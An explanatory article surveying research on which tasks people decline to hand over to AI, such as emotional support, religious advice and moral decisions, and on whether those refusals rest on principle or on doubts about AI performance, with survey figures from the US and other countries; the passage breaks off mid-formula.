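# Which tasks people refuse to hand over to AI, and whether the refusal lasts

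## What counts as refusing to delegate a task to AI?

People readily hand some tasks to artificial intelligence (AI) but refuse to hand over others, most often emotional care, spiritual roles and moral decisions. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied this pattern since the 2010s. Their early work mostly concerned programs that gave advice. Newer studies also cover chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with several steps, such as finding and paying for a flight.

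A person can be willing to talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot and still want the profession of therapist to stay human. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average across the countries, 60.6% agreed that they would use a chatbot for this purpose. But when Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about 940 occupations, therapists were among the few whose work respondents thought should stay closed to AI however good it became, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Neither finding shows whether a person would let a chatbot decide on a treatment.

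### Advice, action, decision, relationship

Delegation means letting an AI carry out a task or make a decision in place of oneself or another person. Taking an AI's advice is not delegation, because the person still acts and is responsible for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition. Yankouskaya and colleagues similarly distinguish accepting AI from delegating to it, since people may agree that a system is technically capable and still not let it act as their doctor.

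A letter of condolence illustrates the difference. A man whose colleague's mother has died can ask a chatbot what people usually write and then write the letter himself, which is taking advice. If he signs a letter that the chatbot drafted, or lets an agent write and send one from his account, AI carries out the task. He can also let the agent decide whether to send a letter, flowers or nothing. The colleague, for her part, may talk to a chatbot about her mother because she has no friend to call. In that case AI fills a relationship, even if nobody writes a letter.

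*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this sequence with 121 adults in the US and the UK. Participants read how three AI advisors, built around each participant's own values, answered eight everyday dilemmas. They then chose which of the three, if any, they would consult about a new situation, allow to draft a message for review, or allow to act for them. They turned down all three in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The consulting and acting figures are the most comparable because both questions covered the same six tasks, including an apology and a conflict with someone close, while the drafting question concerned friends who had written to ask for advice. Participants still let one of the advisors act in most cases, at least hypothetically.

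With condolences, people are uneasy even when AI only drafts the message. Radu (2026), in *When Is Emotion “Real”?*, compares the AI message with a printed sympathy card. People sign cards that contain a stranger's words, and hardly anyone questions whether they count, so the objection to AI messages cannot be only that the words are borrowed. Radu attributes the difference to readers' assumption that a human once wrote the card, and to the card's settled meaning ("I care"), which an AI message has not yet acquired.

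Deciding differs from acting, although any agent that acts makes small decisions along the way. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) had 302 participants consider an AI that either upheld moral rules people had already settled or made the moral decision itself. Preference for the AI averaged 46.9 when it upheld the rules and 34.5 when it made the decision. For example, an agent follows a rule when it sends a letter to everyone on a firm's bereavement list, but decides when it judges which losses deserve a letter.

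Relationships cause the most confusion. In Yankouskaya and colleagues' data, agreement was highest for AI as a companion, at 75.7%, compared with 45.3% for AI as a doctor. But the 75.7% is poor evidence about friendship, because the statement described a companion whose job was "to support me in day-to-day tasks", and someone who only wanted help with a shopping list could agree with that. Neuroscience News then reported that three quarters of people would use an AI tool "as a companion and a friend". Respondents also blur the line between practical help and friendship. In *From the 2026 survey*, by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, one participant likens AI to a friend because it understands, advises, and helps with e-mails and a résumé.

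People can also hand over part of a task. Researchers call it automation when AI does the core work and augmentation when AI assists a person who does it. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, offered respondents four degrees: the person works alone, the person leads and AI assists, AI leads and the person assists, or AI works alone. None of the 100 tasks had an average answer close enough to full automation to count as a preference for it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who already used AI, and treated execution, collaboration, leadership and authority as separate settings. Their respondents often favoured bounded autonomy, in which AI does much of the work while a person keeps oversight or the final say. A man who lets the agent write to his colleague but reads and sends the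 letter himself has chosen bounded autonomy, which neither answer to a yes-or-no question would describe accurately.

### Bad at it, or wrong to use it

Whether a refusal is likely to last depends on the reason for it. A performance-based objection, such as that an AI-written condolence letter is stiff or gets the dead person's name wrong, would go away if the AI did the task well enough. A principle-based objection, such as that the letter is worth something only if the sender came up with the words, remains however well the AI does the task. Friis and Riley, who use these terms, tie principle-based objections to moral repugnance, the judgment that using AI for something is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits.

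An older term, algorithm aversion, covers cases on both sides of this distinction. It means preferring a human to an algorithm even when the algorithm does as well or better, and it goes back to experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. The opposite preference is called algorithm appreciation. Both terms describe which one people choose, whatever their reasons.

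The concept of repugnance came into this field from the economist Alvin Roth. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, began with horse meat, which Californian voters banned from restaurants in 1998 by 60% to 40%. The law still allowed horses to be killed for other purposes, and nobody had been making the voters eat horse meat, so their objection was to other people eating it. In *Morality, money and markets*, a podcast from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Roth now describes a repugnant transaction as one that some people want to engage in and others think they should not be allowed to, for reasons they express in moral terms. Roth has given the most attention to the sale of kidneys. The purest example is dwarf tossing, a bar entertainment that French authorities banned over the protests of a dwarf who made his living from it and who lost his case at the United Nations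 Human Rights Committee. Roth distinguishes repugnance from disgust, as Stanford (2026) notes in presenting Roth's book *Moral Economics*.

Practices can become more or less repugnant over time. Lending at interest was once widely repugnant and in most places no longer is, while slavery was once widely accepted and is now repugnant. Roth adds that such changes can be quite slow. Repugnance is also hard to predict. Many places forbid dwarf tossing, yet wife carrying, a race in which large men carry small women, has a world championship.

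Roth made the link to AI in February 2026, when the Market Designer blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* presented Friis and Riley's results. The meaning of "repugnance" shifted slightly in the process. Roth's definition requires willing parties and an outsider who would stop them. The outsider's objection can be about consequences; Roth remarks that much of the repugnance at paid surrogacy has to do with protecting vulnerable people. Friis and Riley's scale concerns wrongness regardless of benefits. So a man who would never send an AI-written condolence letter, but doesn't mind if others do, feels no repugnance in Roth's sense, even if he refuses on firm principle. A neighbour who wants such letters banned because they might hurt mourners does feel it, though evidence that mourners aren't hurt could change the neighbour's mind.

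Objections of principle and objections to AI's performance are easier to define than to tell apart in practice. Friis and Riley described an AI that outperforms people at lower cost and looked for objections that survived. This test works only if respondents believe the description. Other researchers ask opponents whether their view would change if AI proved safe and beneficial. Those who answer no show consequence insensitivity, as a majority of American opponents did in the study excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). But these respondents are predicting their own reactions, and people can be wrong about what would change their minds.

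*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of military AI, measured agreement with statements of principle, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper acknowledges that such statements are less suited to detecting doubts that depend on results. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) instead sorted the reasons people gave into cost-benefit and rule-based ones. One of its examples of a rule-based reason is "human interaction is better", which could equally be a claim about quality.

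### Whose refusal?

In 2023 Vanderbilt University sent its students a letter, written by ChatGPT, about the shooting at Michigan State University (Weirich 2023, *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*). The user was someone in the administration, the worker was whoever would otherwise have drafted such letters, the recipients were the students, and the public was everyone who read about it in the news. Researchers have surveyed people in all four positions, and answers from one group can't be assumed to hold for another.

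Users disagree a good deal about which tasks they would delegate to AI, so an average of their answers describes few of them. One version of Lubars and Tan's survey covered tasks the respondent would do, and another covered tasks the respondent would ask someone else to do. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the personal version scored 0.063 and the other 0.174. "Breaking up with your romantic partner" was among the most contentious personal tasks.

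Workers know the job and may want to hand parts of it to AI, though their customers might not agree. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. For 46.1% of the tasks, the workers leaned towards automation even after considering job loss and reduced enjoyment.

People affected by a delegated task have a different stake from those who delegate it. In Yankouskaya and colleagues' data, respondents take the place of a patient ("I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor") and of a parent whose child has an AI teacher. Park and colleagues' tasks include screening job candidates, but their participants took the employer's place, so the study did not cover the candidates' views. Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague at the University of Michigan showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology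 by e-mail. Participants who believed a person had written the text found the sender genuine and thoughtful, while those who knew that AI had written the same text found the sender lazy and insincere, a drop called the label effect.

Receivers do not always react that way. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort, and one nearly cried when she learned that her mother had consulted a chatbot about how to talk to her. All of them had used AI for such advice, which may have made them lenient. A more important reason may be that the mother only took advice, while the Michigan senders let AI write the message.

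People judge how others use AI, even when they don't share those people's situation. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, a University of Kent paper by Scott Claessens and colleagues, reports six studies with 3,935 British participants. They thought less of people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, even when those people finished the task themselves and were open about the help. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, more thought chatbots hurt people who use them for support with loneliness than thought they help. Lonely users might answer differently about themselves.

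### How researchers measure it

Most of the evidence consists of ratings, which are cheap to collect and let researchers compare many tasks on one scale. Wheeler and colleagues covered 45 uses of AI in nine areas of life by having each respondent rate one use from each area. Ratings can rank tasks, but they can't show what a person would give up to have a human do one, since giving a high score requires no sacrifice.

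Hypothetical choices come closer to refusal than ratings do, because the respondent must take one option and leave another. Choices and ratings can conflict. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a research review, reports that people often rate AI's words as more empathic than human ones and still prefer empathy from a human. But a hypothetical choice is still only a stated preference. Park and colleagues' participants picked an advisor to act for them without seeing what it would do, and no one received a real apology.

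Observed behaviour shows what people do when the choice is real, but it can also mislead. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports an experiment in which 450 remote workers categorised images with the help of AI recommendations and could get a longer contract if they impressed an evaluator. The workers followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their results got worse. Someone who saw only their choices might have concluded that they were averse to algorithms, when they were protecting their image. The experiment also tested advice on a routine job, which is very different from the tasks around a funeral.

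Usage records cover far more people than any experiment, but they show only what people did with the products available. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation in *Future of Work with AI Agents* made up 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Reluctance cannot explain this low share, since these workers were the keenest. Perhaps the tools did not suit their tasks, or their employers did not allow them. Heavy use is also hard to interpret. It may reflect path dependence, in which using a source of help once makes people more likely to choose it again, and people can use AI for a task while disapproving of doing so. An Associated Press story of November 2026, published by Emirates 24|7 as *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026), describes people who feel guilty about using ChatGPT for personal messages, yet usage records count each of those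 messages as a task willingly handed over.

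## Which tasks do people hand over, and which do they keep for humans?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, Americans were most willing to hand over logistics to AI and most reluctant to hand over emotional support, faith and love. But most also accepted AI for some tasks with serious moral consequences, such as identifying crime suspects, and nearly half wanted it to have no part in decisions on health insurance claims, which look like office work. These findings only partly support the common summary that people accept AI for physical and logistical work and refuse it for emotional and moral roles.

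### Everyday life

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed people between April and July 2026. For each use of AI, they asked respondents to assume that an AI could do the whole task and say how much of it they would want the AI to do, from none (0) to all (4). The table gives the average score for each of the nine areas of life, with examples of the uses rated.

| Area | Examples of uses | Average (0–4) |
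|---|---|---|
| Travel | booking flights, packing lists, tracing a lost bag | 2.40 |
| Communication | drafting messages, translation, making appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | flashcards, language practice, coding | 2.26 |
| Household | recipes, heating and lighting, checking for gas leaks | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | budgets, subscriptions, credit scores | 2.07 |
| Work | expense claims, reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
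| Physical health | explaining symptoms, tracking medication, workout plans | 1.95 |
| Creative work | illustrations, video editing, stories | 1.93 |
| Mental health | coping strategies, journaling, support in distress | 1.51 |

Mental health is the only area that clearly differs from the rest. The other eight lie within half a point of one another, close to the answer "a moderate amount". In a survey of 289 people, gaps as small as the one between creative work and physical health mean little.

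Mental health's low average comes mainly from people who want no AI at all. "None" made up 31.8% of answers, compared with 18.7% for personal finance, the next highest. Another 10.0% wanted AI to do the entire task, about the same as for physical health (10.4%) and work (11.1%). So roughly two thirds of respondents would still give AI some part in mental health tasks, usually as a helper. Among those who described what they wanted from AI when they were in distress, 91.9% asked it to suggest, explain or work alongside them, and one wanted "a sounding board". For making appointments, 76.8% asked it to carry out the task. Wheeler and colleagues asked only people who wanted at least a little AI to describe what they wanted from it, so these descriptions leave out the refusers.

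In personal finance, 17.0% of answers gave AI the entire task and 18.7% gave it none of the task, so an average near the middle also hides disagreement between two groups.

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a human-AI team with each task. On average, they trusted the team (3.43) about as much as the human alone (3.41), and they trusted the AI alone less (3.02). Trust in the AI alone was lowest for mental health, at 2.49, and highest for learning and travel, at about 3.3.

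Trust was also the strongest predictor of how much people would hand over. With other factors held constant, one more point of trust went with almost half a point more automation. Respondents were supposed to assume that the AI could do the whole task, but their doubts about it still seem to have shaped their answers, which makes the low scores harder to read as objections of principle. Privacy concerns were highest in mental health and finance, but they did not predict preferences once other factors were held constant. People who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted somewhat less automation.

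Tasks rank differently by how much people would pay to automate them. Respondents would pay a median of $15 once for an automated version of a work task and $5 for a travel task, even though travel had the highest score for automation. Perhaps people expect travel help to be free because maps and booking sites already are. The median for mental health was also $5, and 43.9% of answers were zero. Ratings of how much AI should do are therefore a poor guide to how much people value having it done.

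Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were keener on AI than most Americans. More than half used chatbots daily or several times a day, and 61.9% had a positive attitude to AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a national survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, found that only 10% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 50% were more concerned than excited. The general public would probably give lower scores throughout Wheeler and colleagues' table. The ranking of tasks may differ less, because mental health also came well below analytical tasks in the national survey.

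### Work

Workers' wishes for AI at work look much like people's wishes for AI in everyday life, with most tasks rated in the middle. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Stanford researchers asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 to rate only tasks they knew from their own jobs, on a scale from 1 (AI should not do it at all) to 5 (AI should do it entirely). Only 7.11% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.16% averaged 2 or less.

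The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, given in 69.38% of the responses that favoured automation at least moderately. Repetitiveness came up in 46.6% and stress in 25.5%. These workers mostly wanted to get rid of chores rather than have AI take over the job.

The same study introduced a Human Agency Scale, which rates how much a person should be involved in a task. At H1 the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own, at H2 it needs minimal human input, and at H3 the person and the agent are equal partners. At H4 the agent needs a person's input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Workers chose H3 most often in 45.2% of occupations. In nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought technically necessary, according to a summary by Wheeler and colleagues.

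"Wanted" may be too strong a word, because the question was how much collaboration with the AI a worker would need to complete the task effectively. Someone who chose H4 may have enjoyed the work and wished to stay involved, or may have thought that AI in early 2025 would do it badly. Better AI would greatly weaken the second motive but wouldn't affect the first.

Workers' spoken answers suggest that the second motive was common. When they described how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28.0% expressed fears or negative feelings. Of these, 45.0% distrusted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23.0% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% (under 5% of all the workers) said that AI lacked human qualities. This last group spoke of losing the human touch or creative control, and the researchers connect their worries with the pattern of ratings in arts, design and media.

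The study used records from the chatbot Claude to show a mismatch between the tasks workers want to automate and the tasks people use AI for. There is a similar mismatch in investment. The researchers matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products address, and 41.0% of these matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate, whether or not AI could do them. AI has become far more capable since 2025, so the experts' ratings of what it can do are out of date. But the 41.0% doesn't depend on those ratings, and it would fall only if workers changed their minds or start-ups chose other tasks.

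### Healthcare

Within a single field, people can be willing to hand over some tasks and unwilling to hand over others. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. For each of eight tasks, respondents could accept AI on its own, accept it if a human did a final review, or want it to have no part.

Translating for patients was the most widely accepted task, with 78% open to AI doing it (52% with human review and 26% without) and 12% wanting no AI. Solid majorities also accepted AI for scheduling. About half or more accepted AI with human review for analysing and explaining scans and lab tests. Few people supported AI diagnosis without human review. Decisions on insurance claims were the least accepted task, with 46% wanting no AI involvement and only 5% willing to let AI decide alone.

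Two other surveys from 2026 found a similar order. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 56% wanted to know if AI was scheduling their appointments, 64% if it was handling prescription refills, and larger shares if it was doing tasks closer to treatment. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a poll of 1,000 adults, 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Majorities would also trust only a human to give emotional support or decide whether a medicine was necessary.

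Americans are generally open to AI in healthcare if a person reviews what it does. But Yam and colleagues found that 60% were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, while 30% were comfortable. About half expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse.

At the same time, a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), and nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. These users may largely be people who are already comfortable with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can also ignore the advice, while a patient whose doctor relies on AI may not know how much of the decision came from the machine.

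Comfort with AI also varies by demographic group. In the *Appendix* to the June survey (Pasquini, 2026), 65% of women were uncomfortable with a doctor using AI, compared with 54% of men. Adults under 30 were more uncomfortable (68%) than those aged 65 and over (57%), although Kennedy and colleagues found that younger adults interact with AI much more often. Of people with postgraduate degrees, 41% were comfortable. For prescription refills, a routine task, 86% of upper-income adults accepted AI, compared with 59% of lower-income adults.

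### Faith, love and public life

Outside work and medicine, the surveys find the firmest refusals in matters of faith and love. Kennedy and colleagues asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various parts of society. The shares who accepted at least a small role were:

- weather forecasting, 74%
- searching for financial crimes, 70%
- searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, 70%
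- developing new medicines, 66%
- identifying suspects in a crime, 61%
- mental health support, 46%

By contrast, 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that respondents also did not want AI to decide how to govern the country.

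Accepting a small role for AI shows only limited support. No more than about a third of Americans wanted AI to play a big role in any of these areas, including weather forecasting, which has relied mainly on computer models for decades. The questions were also about society in general, so the answers may not match what people would choose for themselves. Someone who thinks AI should have no place in religion might still ask a chatbot to explain a psalm, and someone who accepts AI in police work might object if they became a suspect.

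### Cases that break the usual split

Police work is the clearest counterexample to the idea that people refuse to give AI moral roles. Identifying a suspect can put an innocent person in a cell, and a search for benefit fraud can cost a poor family its income, yet most Americans accept AI in both. They are more reluctant to accept AI decisions on insurance claims, which also affect people's money and health. One possible explanation is that in the police and fraud questions the AI searches and a person presumably decides what to do with the result, while in the insurance question the AI decides.

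Other results show the same distinction. People accept AI reading a scan if a human reviews it, but object to an AI diagnosis without that review. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted AI to manage changes to health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times and ask before confirming. The distinction between preparing a decision and making it fits these cases better than one between logistics and morals. It does not fit religious advice, because an AI that gives such advice decides nothing, yet Americans rejected that role more than any other in Kennedy and colleagues' survey.

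Personal communication seems to be an exception to the split in the other direction. It is about relationships, yet Wheeler and colleagues' respondents put it almost level with travel, and 25.3% of their answers gave AI the entire task, the highest share of any area. The examples in the table explain much of this. They include translation, meeting notes, appointments and customer service, along with drafting messages and e-mails, but no wedding vows or letters of condolence. People readily delegate administrative communication, but this result is little evidence of how they treat messages in which their own feelings matter.

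Creative work is not obviously moral or logistical, so it fits neither half of the usual summary, and people are lukewarm about handing it to AI. It came eighth of Wheeler and colleagues' nine areas, and 18.3% of answers gave AI no part. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) lists creative tasks among those in which most Americans don't want AI. Kennedy and colleagues' report covers a slightly different question, finding that 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively. *From political speeches to songs* (Kennedy, 2025) is more directly relevant. Respondents imagined learning afterwards that AI had been involved in seven things people usually do, including a painting they had really liked. Reactions leaned negative in all seven cases, but large numbers said the news would not change their view. These reactions are much milder than the rejection of AI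 in religion.

This summary is weakest on physical work, because these surveys hardly cover it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* left out robots and considered only tasks that people can do on a computer. Wheeler and colleagues asked about planning a commute and planning a workout, which are different from driving or playing a sport. Their physical health category is physical only in that it concerns the body, and people rated it no higher than office work. Friis and Riley's ranking of occupations includes manual jobs, but it concerns who should hold a job, and a person may think warehouse work is fit for machines without wanting a robot in their kitchen.

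Many US drivers don't trust a car to drive itself, even though driving is a physical and logistical task, the kind people are usually said to hand over. The American motoring organisation AAA reported in early 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about six in ten were afraid to. The obvious explanation is fear of a crash, which is an objection to the technology's performance rather than a moral or emotional one. The strength of a refusal therefore doesn't reveal the type of objection behind it.

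### How American is this picture?

All the surveys so far in this section come from the United States, and even there, opinion differs widely between groups. 65% of Asian Americans were open to AI playing some role in decisions on insurance claims, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black Americans.

The 35-country survey that Yankouskaya and colleagues analysed suggests that the order of tasks can change too. Its respondents were readier to use a chatbot for a minor mental health problem than to let an AI-generated doctor diagnose them, whereas Americans in Wheeler and colleagues' survey were readier to use AI for physical health than for mental health. Some of this reversal must come from the questions, because a chat about a minor problem is a smaller commitment than a diagnosis. The international respondents were also internet users answering in 2023, before most people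 had used an AI agent. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that mental health comes last everywhere. Where therapists are scarce or expensive, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all.

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong et al., 2024) provides a more direct comparison, based on a survey of 500 people in each country about AI as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. Fear was among the highest in the United States, India and Saudi Arabia, and among the lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges were the most feared in nearly every country. So reluctance about AI judges seems to be widely shared, but overall reluctance is probably higher in American surveys than in much of the world. People may also accept an AI they fear, for example by choosing an AI doctor over a three-month wait.

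## What makes a task seem off limits for AI?

Surveys rank the tasks that people keep for humans, but they don't explain people's choices, such as why Americans so firmly reject religious advice from AI. Researchers have proposed several explanations. A task may seem to depend on intuition, or it may require attention to a particular person. People may distrust the AI or think that using it would be wrong. These explanations account for many of the same refusals today, but they have different implications for what would end them.

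### Matters of intuition

The marketing researchers Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argue in *Let the Machine Decide* that people trust algorithms with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, and distrust them with subjective tasks, which depend on opinion or intuition. Consumers considered algorithms better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, and worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. Castelo and colleagues explain that most people think machines can reason but have no feelings or intuition, so they expect algorithms to do badly at tasks where people rely on those.

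The team tested the idea with four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. Of the people who saw the dating advertisements, 2.1% clicked on the human adviser and 0.5% on the algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. These are real choices, although clicking on an advertisement involves no commitment.

A second experiment, reported in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), compared two advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only offered the advice, while the other also said that "objective, quantifiable data" was the best basis for choosing whom to date. More people clicked on the one with the added claim. The claim may have made dating seem more measurable, but it also gave people a reason to click.

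A third experiment gives stronger evidence because all participants did the same task, predicting the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. The first group scored 0.41 on the researchers' measure of reliance, and the second scored 0.22. The gap disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) among participants who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

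If people object to AI because they expect it to do a task badly, evidence that it does the task well should change their minds, but Castelo and colleagues found that such evidence persuades people less when the task seems subjective. Perhaps people doubt that anyone can measure success at a task like choosing a partner, so an algorithm's good record means little to them.

More recent data on advice show a similar order of tasks. Participants in *Me vs. the machine* rated ten topics from 0 (prefer advice from AI) to 100 (prefer advice from a human). The average rating was 62.9, and only technology and software, at 46.1, leaned toward AI. Participants preferred human advice most strongly for dating and relationships.

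Yet people can also prefer an algorithm's judgement about love. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 286 people to play matchmaker for a woman called Julia or a man called Mike. Participants read a description, saw a photograph of a possible date and predicted, on scales up to 100, how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find this person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. They then received advice and could revise their predictions. Everyone got the same numbers, averaged from the forecasts of 48 other people, but some participants read that an algorithm had produced them.

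The researchers measured the weight that each participant gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight participants gave to advice was scored from 0, if they ignored it, to 1, if they adopted it completely. In the matchmaking task, they gave a weight of 0.38 to the "algorithm" and 0.26 to the 48 people. Participants also relied more on the "algorithm" when they guessed a man's weight from a photograph (0.45 against 0.30) and predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the matchmaking result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

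Both teams studied dating, but Logg and colleagues' participants estimated numbers about a stranger, while the Facebook users were considering help with their own love lives. Two tasks can be equally subjective even if one feels much more personal.

### Capability and personal attention

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu of MIT and six colleagues, proposes a capability-personalization framework. Under this framework, people prefer AI to a human when the AI seems more capable and the task does not seem to need tailoring to the individual. If either condition fails, they prefer the human.

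A meta-analysis combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated the 93 situations in these studies for how capable AI seemed and how much personal tailoring the task needed. The analysis expresses preferences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People preferred AI when it seemed capable and the task needed little personal tailoring (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50).

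According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI's forecasts of a product's sales, which involve nobody's personal circumstances. They are reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it does both at least as well as people, because they want the answer to fit them. Running an experiment with human participants needs little tailoring, but people still prefer a human to do it because they don't think AI is good enough at it. How much tailoring a task seems to need depends on who is judging. A recruiter may consider ranking résumés an impersonal chore, while applicants feel that their own application deserves individual attention.

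The framework helps reconcile the two best-known findings in the field. Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion among people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, which made it seem less capable. Logg and colleagues' participants saw no mistakes, and they were estimating things that had little to do with themselves. Logg and colleagues also point out that Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the algorithm perform, chose its forecasts more often than human ones. Dietvorst's work did not show a general dislike of algorithms, though later writers often cited it as proof of one.

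However, algorithm appreciation weakened when Logg and colleagues' participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and another person's. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In both cases, people probably saw less advantage in the algorithm because they thought well of their own judgement.

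The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation* shows how the two conditions combine. The researchers split the situations at the median rating on each dimension, and the table gives the average preference for each resulting group. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI.

| | Less need for tailoring | More need for tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

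Only one of the four groups favours AI, as the framework predicts. The differences among the other three are less certain, since their averages all lay between −0.36 and −0.47 when eight outliers were excluded. Study results also vary widely within each group. In the group that favours AI, the 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study there could plausibly find a preference for humans.

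The supplement also tests the popular idea that people keep emotional tasks for humans. Thirteen coders rated how much each situation involved emotions. Where AI seemed capable, people's slight preference for it was not reliably different from zero in either emotional (0.18) or unemotional situations (0.07). Where AI seemed less capable, people preferred humans about equally in both (−0.50 and −0.53). Emotion therefore adds nothing to the prediction once perceived capability is taken into account. But none of the studies is later than 2022, so they predate wide use of chatbots that can talk with someone about their grief.

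In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu attributes the demand for tailoring to people's wish to see themselves as unique. Researchers have given a similar explanation in medicine. *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, lists an experiment by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge in which people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient.

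The worry about personalization can be either kind of objection. A patient who thinks that AI treats everyone alike is objecting to its performance, and that objection might fade once an AI remembered years of the patient's history and used it well. Another patient may want a human being to know them, and a better memory would not help with that. The framework puts both under the need for personalization, so it can predict that they will refuse today but not whether they will still refuse in ten years.

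Whether a task seems off limits may also depend on which human the AI would replace. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026) reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Jussupow and colleagues found aversion strongest when the human alternative was an expert or someone close to the user. People may therefore reject an AI that would replace their own doctor but accept the same AI in place of a stranger on a helpline.

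Study design also affects the results. In Qin and colleagues' data, the preference for AI was stronger when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. In a separate meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 participants, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a modest average resistance to AI (*d* = −0.21), which they consider strongly dependent on context and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

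### Distrust or dislike

Before the capability-personalization framework, Lubars and Tan proposed that how much of a task people hand over depends on their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. In their survey, willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust, both in the machine's ability (0.52 for people's own tasks) and that it would protect the person's interests and values (0.48). Willingness was lower for tasks that needed social skills (−0.30) or creativity (−0.22), and it had no reliable correlation with risk or motivation.

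Motivation may matter for some tasks. Respondents wanted less AI involvement in reading bedtime stories to their child than in scheduling an important business meeting, although the meeting seemed riskier and they trusted AI's ability about equally for both. The most obvious difference was that they would enjoy reading the stories. Only about five people rated each task, so this example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

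Lack of trust and plain dislike can produce the same refusal. The economist Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates them with a model first built to study gender discrimination. Someone judges a piece of work of uncertain quality *q*, knowing whether a human or an algorithm produced it (*g*) and having some evidence of its quality (*s*). The judge approves the work if

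E[*q* | *s*, *g*] ≥ *c*<sub>*g*</sub>

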